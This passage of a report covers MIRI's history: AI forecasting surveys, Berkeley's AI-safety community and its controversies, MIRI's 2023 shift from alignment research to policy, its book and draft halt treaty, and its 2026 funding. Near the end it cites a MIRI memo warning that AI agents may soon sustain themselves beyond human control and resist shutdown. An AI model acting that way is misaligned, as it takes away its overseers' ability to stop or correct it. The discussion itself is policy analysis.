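The main problem was that the answers depended heavily on wording. Some respondents were instead asked a nearly equivalent question, about when machines could take over every occupation, and their combined forecast put the 50 per cent point about 120 years away. The researchers who replied may also have differed from the four in five who did not, and people who are good at building AI may not be good at forecasting it. AI Impacts ran larger surveys in 2022 and 2023. The second produced much earlier dates, and an article in *Scientific American* argued that it exaggerated the risk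 of catastrophe.

### Berkeley in 2025 and 2026

The main groups now working in Berkeley have very different connections to MIRI.

| Group | Work | Connection to MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Forecasting | MIRI is its fiscal sponsor |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | LessWrong and the Lighthaven campus | Yudkowsky started LessWrong; a MIRI employee helped to revive it |
| Redwood Research | Experiments on AI safety | Its chief executive used to work at MIRI |
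| Constellation | Shared offices and fellowships | MIRI probably helped to set it up |
| CHAI | University research | Joint events; a former MIRI researcher later worked there |
| METR | Tests of what AI systems can do | Indirect: it grew out of a centre founded by Christiano |
| FAR.AI | Research and a co-working space, FAR Labs | Indirect: it shared the Lightcone Offices with AI Impacts |

Only AI Impacts relies on MIRI for its legal existence. Other groups' links to MIRI are mostly personal or historical, and the newer groups often have stronger ties to one another and to their funders. Holden Karnofsky, for example, declined to recommend MIRI to GiveWell's donors in 2012 but later sat on Redwood's board while helping to run Open Philanthropy.

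### The costs of a close-knit scene

In 2022 ES and Vaidehi told newcomers to expect a community that was largely white and male and could feel "doom-y". They also warned that having so many funders and organisations in one place complicated social life. The shared offices were selective, and people they turned away might never learn why.

Habryka helped create this arrangement and came to regret parts of it. In messages that Lightcone published when it closed its offices, he wrote that he feared the offices had entrenched a social hierarchy. He had felt strong pressure to keep out "interesting but socially slightly awkward people" and had given in, which he thought was probably a terrible mistake. Many alignment researchers had told him that the local social environment made it hard to think clearly, and some thought better after leaving Berkeley. He did not know whether the evidence supported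 them.

Habryka's doubts had grown after FTX collapsed amid fraud in November 2022. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism. Habryka no longer trusted the wider network enough to keep helping it grow, though he acknowledged that some of this might be ordinary discomfort at seeing a community become more professional. Little of his criticism was about MIRI. In the same set of messages, his colleague Ben listed MIRI among the projects whose values he shared, and complained that such projects had closed or lacked support.

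Outsiders have described the field as insular too. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra compares academics' old suspicion of AI safety to the way people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

More serious allegations appeared in March 2023, when Ellen Huet of *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported accounts of sexual harassment and abuse among the Bay Area's rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers. The article drew on interviews with eight women and focused more on the wider scene, where work, housing and dating often overlapped, than on MIRI as an employer. Some members of the community replied that organisers had already barred several of the accused men from events.

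The best-known complaint about MIRI itself came from Jessica Taylor, one of the researchers who left in 2017. In October 2021 she published "My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR" on LessWrong. Taylor wrote that MIRI had become very secretive and had told researchers not to ask one another about their work because some projects were secret. She also said she had been discouraged from writing a post about when AI might arrive, on the grounds that a serious public discussion could bring it sooner. Taylor had a psychotic episode in October 2017 and connected it partly with the atmosphere around the two organisations.

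Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger prominent in the community, replied that a separate social circle Taylor belonged to was a more likely cause than MIRI. Taylor disputed this. Her description of the secrecy fits MIRI's 2018 nondisclosure policy, but the policy cannot show how secrecy affected the people who worked there.

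## Why did MIRI turn from technical research to policy and communication?

MIRI changed course because its leaders lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and then, more than two years later, found the public and politicians more willing to listen than they had expected. MIRI made the shift during 2023 and explained it in full on 4 January 2024.

### Research behind closed doors

In 2017 MIRI began a research programme that needed software engineers as well as mathematicians. Developers make today's AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a network a little at a time until it performs better. Nobody designs the reasoning that results, and it is hard to inspect. MIRI wanted a different way to build powerful systems, so that people could understand how they worked from the start.

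In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) credited the ideas to Yudkowsky, the researcher Benya Fallenstein and himself. The team tested its intuitions by writing code, much of it in Haskell, a functional programming language. Soares did not expect the new methods to sort pictures of cats any time soon. The goal was "deconfusion", his term for becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which baffled the best mathematicians of 1700 but is manageable for a student today because later mathematicians worked out the right concepts.

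MIRI set out to hire ten research staff in 2018 and 2019. By its 2018 fundraiser MIRI had a net gain of two.

Most of the work stayed private. Soares argued that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and that it was hard to tell in advance which ideas would do so. Researchers also said they thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. Soares expected the secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, would get less criticism from outsiders, and would have less to show donors. The secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the ideas were bad or MIRI gave up on them too soon.

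In the same post, Soares rejected the course MIRI would later take. He wrote that outreach could be valuable, but that plenty of other people were doing it and MIRI's comparative advantage was in research.

### Two years without a plan

In December 2020 Soares announced that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Part of the trouble was that progress was too slow given how soon they thought human-level AI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved on to new experiments.

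MIRI listed three possible futures, all of them research programmes. It might house a wider mix of approaches, commit to an entirely new one, or reuse parts of the old theory. It was also pessimistic about most of what other alignment researchers were doing, so it was unlikely to join another group's programme.

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, supporting its remaining research on a small scale, and writing up its views, partly through long dialogues with people who disagreed. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that the situation looked "incredibly grim". Spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. Soares later said that morale was low in these years and that he saw few hopeful paths.

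### The events of 2023

In February 2023 Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast Bankless, and in March he published an article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. The article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. MIRI was surprised by how reasonably many non-specialists reacted.

Yudkowsky wrote in the article that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, a line critics found easy to mock. Gretta Duleba, who helped edit the draft and later became MIRI's communications manager, said they had not foreseen how people would take the wording, and called it a mistake.

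GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, was more impressive than some of MIRI's staff had expected, which made them more pessimistic about finding a technical solution in time. GPT-4 also made the danger easier to explain. Duleba thought that once ordinary people could try it for themselves, talk of much more capable AI stopped sounding like science fiction.

Support then came from inside the field. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent deep learning researchers, spoke publicly about the risk. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Later in the year Malo Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, took part in one of the US Senate's AI Insight Forums. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking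 participants how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

MIRI had long put more hope in technical work than in an international halt because a halt seemed so difficult, even though nobody had made much technical progress. It then reversed that judgement, but it still called policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" and every other plan it knew of even less likely to succeed.

The evidence for the hopeful half of this argument was fairly weak. A widely read article and a question from a senator show that people were paying attention, but they don't show that governments would agree to a treaty. At least one event on MIRI's list, the Senate forum, came too late to contribute to the decision, because MIRI had already announced by October 2023 that technical research was no longer its top priority.

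In the same announcement, MIRI reported a change of leadership. Bourgon, previously chief operating officer, took over from Soares on a trial basis in February and officially in June. Soares became president and Yudkowsky chair of the board. Soares said the change largely recognised that Bourgon had been running MIRI day to day for years, but he also thought Bourgon was better placed to use the new political openings. The three men disagreed about which technical research was promising, so the board gave each a budget to fund his own choices.

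The strategy MIRI published in January 2024 had three objectives. The first was policy, specifically an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood how to control it and could keep it out of dangerous hands. The second was communication, which MIRI saw mainly as a means to the first. The third was research, which would continue, partly to support the other two, but probably with a lower priority.

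If governments were not ready for a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous projects later. MIRI did not want to ban superintelligence forever. Yudkowsky and Soares thought people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, and leave alignment to the smarter humans who resulted.

### Doubts about the new strategy

MIRI's announcement included an objection from Lisa Thiergart, its new research manager. She supported a short-term push on policy but thought MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium and long term lay more in research. She wanted more experimental work, and research that regulators could use, such as safety standards with reliable measurements. She also expected more from persuading AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from substantial regulation within three years.

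Soares had made a similar point about comparative advantage in 2018. MIRI had no record in government. Duleba said in October 2023 that it was unlikely to create a policy division, because American law limits how much charities like MIRI can spend on lobbying. MIRI eventually built a team that did research for policymakers. This met part of Thiergart's objection, though the team's main subject became how to halt AI development.

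Another critic thought the pessimism was premature. The critic estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. In the late nineteenth century, physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that light supposedly travelled through, because they were committed to the wrong ideas about space and time. Once Einstein dropped those ideas, progress was fast. MIRI might similarly think alignment is harder than it is because of the limits of its own concepts.

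This is a good argument against declaring alignment impossible, and one reply was sympathetic to most of it. But MIRI's claim was about whether there was enough time to solve it. In a poll that autumn, the median MIRI researcher expected human-level AI in nine years. If sudden breakthroughs are possible but unpredictable, a halt would give more people a chance to make one. The critic's worry about morale is harder to dismiss, since a famous research group that says the problem is out of reach may discourage newcomers from trying. Some readers said MIRI's apparent surrender had demoralised them.

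The third objection was that MIRI could lose credibility. If it told the world that alignment was extremely hard, and researchers then appeared to make progress, people might stop listening to MIRI about anything. This could happen even if the progress wasn't real, because most people could not tell the difference.

A MIRI employee replied that MIRI should say what it believed, and that people should trust it less if it turned out to be wrong. The employee added that MIRI did not rest its whole case on the claim. Policymakers could easily check that alignment was unsolved and that experts disagreed about how to solve it, but not that a solution was generations away. This is a reasonable defence of MIRI's honesty, but a further comment pointed out that if MIRI was wrong, people who wanted a pause for different reasons could also lose credibility by association.

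### New teams, and the end of an old one

Duleba published MIRI's communications strategy in May 2024 under the heading "Shut it Down". It was aimed mainly at policymakers and their staff, then at the people who advise them, especially on national security, and at the general public. Several people had told Duleba to be more diplomatic. MIRI rejected the advice. It argued that many other groups were already offering milder versions of the message, sometimes while agreeing with MIRI in private, and that only the full version could justify such drastic measures.

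The strategy included a new website, a short book and a detailed online reference. MIRI would not organise protests or build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities. It also wanted to rely less on Yudkowsky, because his limited time and energy were already restricting what it could do, and hoped to find another spokesperson.

The Technical Governance Team started work the same year. By June 2024 it had commented on draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, and on an AI risk framework from four senators, including Mitt Romney. In 2024 and 2025 it joined the working groups for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI.

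The Agent Foundations team did not fit the new plan. MIRI (2024) announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of June to become independent researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares, who had originally sponsored the team, no longer expected its work to produce significant results in time. MIRI considered keeping the team as a separate group under fiscal sponsorship, as it does with AI Impacts, but decided against it.

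The decision puzzled some supporters. One reader asked why an organisation that wanted to buy time would not sponsor research that could use it. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI still funded some alignment work and thought Agent Foundations did more good than harm, but that its leaders were not hopeful enough about the research to support it themselves. This answer is consistent with the leaders' views, although fiscal sponsorship would have required less support than employing the team.

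Another supporter had drafted an open letter against the split, but after talking to the researchers concluded that they would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work. According to a later comment on MIRI's newsletter, no such organisation had emerged. A new group called AFFINE had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received relatively little, and it looked as if the researchers would have to seek funding individually.

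For most of 2024 MIRI had few visible results from the change. A reader complained that its end-of-year update contained "barely any details" of what MIRI had done. An employee replied that the year had gone largely into hiring, moving to a larger office and preparing long projects, and accepted that donors might reasonably wait to see results. MIRI was not yet asking urgently for money (MIRI 2024).

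### A book and a draft treaty

The largest of those projects was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. They argue that if anybody builds superintelligence with methods remotely like today's, everyone on Earth will die, and that people can still prevent this by not building it. MIRI organised its communications team around the launch that year.

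The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and *The New Yorker* included it among the best books of the year so far. Its endorsers included Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke, a retired three-star general, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. MIRI (2025) described journalists' reactions as often polarised, with some calling the book essential and others dismissing it. Interviews with the two men received millions of views. By mid-2026 the book was available in seven other languages, but MIRI expected no net income from it because producing and promoting it had cost far more than it earned.

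Views and sales are weak measures of persuasion. MIRI also reported that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, and that conversations with policymakers had become more productive. These are MIRI's own reports, and it acknowledged that it was not yet clear how much would lead to action.

The book argued for a halt, and the governance team tried to show what one would involve. The team published a draft treaty alongside the book and a fuller version in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit how much computing power anybody could use to train an AI system, and would ban research that brought superintelligence closer. Because the members would not trust one another, they would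 track AI chips and check what people used them for. Existing AI applications that are safe would remain available.

The team had compared four broad ways in which governments might respond to AI, and judged that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. Supporters of the other approaches would dispute that comparison, and getting rival governments to agree to a halt would be difficult. MIRI has since tried to show that China might be willing. A memo by Joe Rogero, which MIRI updated in October 2026, collects statements from Chinese officials and other prominent figures in favour of international cooperation on AI.

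### Money and politics in 2026

At the end of 2025 MIRI had about seven full-time communications staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares. Its governance recruits included Brian Abeyta, a former Pakistan director at the White House National Security Council. *MIRI Newsletter 124* (Stewart, 2025) also reported that Bourgon had testified about superintelligence before a Canadian House of Commons committee.

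MIRI budgeted about $8 million for 2026, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research (now mostly on governance), and the rest for operations.

MIRI did not know whether the donors who had funded its mathematical research would also fund its policy and communication work. In December 2025 it ran its first fundraiser in six years and raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target, including $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. About 350 people gave, more than half of them new donors. An employee admitted to a sceptical donor that MIRI's past was a poor guide to its new projects, apart from the book (MIRI 2025).

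MIRI then received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Good Ventures. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the fundraiser and these gifts roughly tripled its reserves. MIRI is now financially secure for several years, largely because of Moskovitz's gift.

With more money, MIRI tried to reach people who did not already worry about extinction. In the spring of 2026 it started AI StopWatch, which publishes daily news and commentary on subjects such as jobs, robots and privacy. MIRI hopes that people who read these will also read its views on the long-term danger. Soares and Bourgon now make many of its public appearances. A workshop at a major machine learning conference accepted six papers from the governance team. MIRI also published an article in *The Hill*, a newspaper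 read in Congress, urging the US government to lead a global halt.

Its effect in Washington is hard to detect. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a livestreamed forum on the existential threat from AI and said there had been "no serious discussion" of it in the Senate.

The AI companies changed their position faster. In June Anthropic said that the world would benefit from being able to slow work on the most advanced AI, or to stop it for a while. MIRI responded in its newsletter by asking supporters to contact their representatives and call for an international halt. The newsletter also advertised a protest march in San Francisco, although MIRI had decided in 2024 not to invest in grassroots campaigning.

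That summer, in a joint statement, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI progress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covered the statement in his newsletter. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He complained that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other than about acting responsibly, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Several chief executives also called for a slowdown.

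MIRI greeted these events as the start of a global conversation about AI. Like the off switch MIRI asked for in 2024, the employees' request would give governments the means to slow AI down before they had decided to do so. But the companies' proposals fall well short of the halt MIRI wants. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that developers should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and he opposes a general pause. MIRI has also argued that little time is left to keep control by simpler means. In another memo, it warns that AI agents will probably soon be able to sustain themselves outside human control, so that a company or government could not simply shut them down.

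### What changed in Berkeley

The new teams are still mostly in Berkeley. MIRI considers remote work in governance jobs only for exceptional candidates, and it advertised its 2026 communications jobs as on-site. The mathematicians of the Agent Foundations team no longer work for MIRI, and the research workshops that brought visitors to the city have not returned. But Brewer and Barnett offered the 2026 governance fellows who lived nearby the use of the office throughout.

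Much of MIRI's public work now happens outside Berkeley. Bourgon, Soares and the governance researchers have done most of its talking to policymakers, chiefly in the US federal government. In 2025, governance researcher Aaron Scher spoke to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers about how to verify limits on AI. In 2026, Soares gave a book talk at Harvard that spread widely on TikTok.
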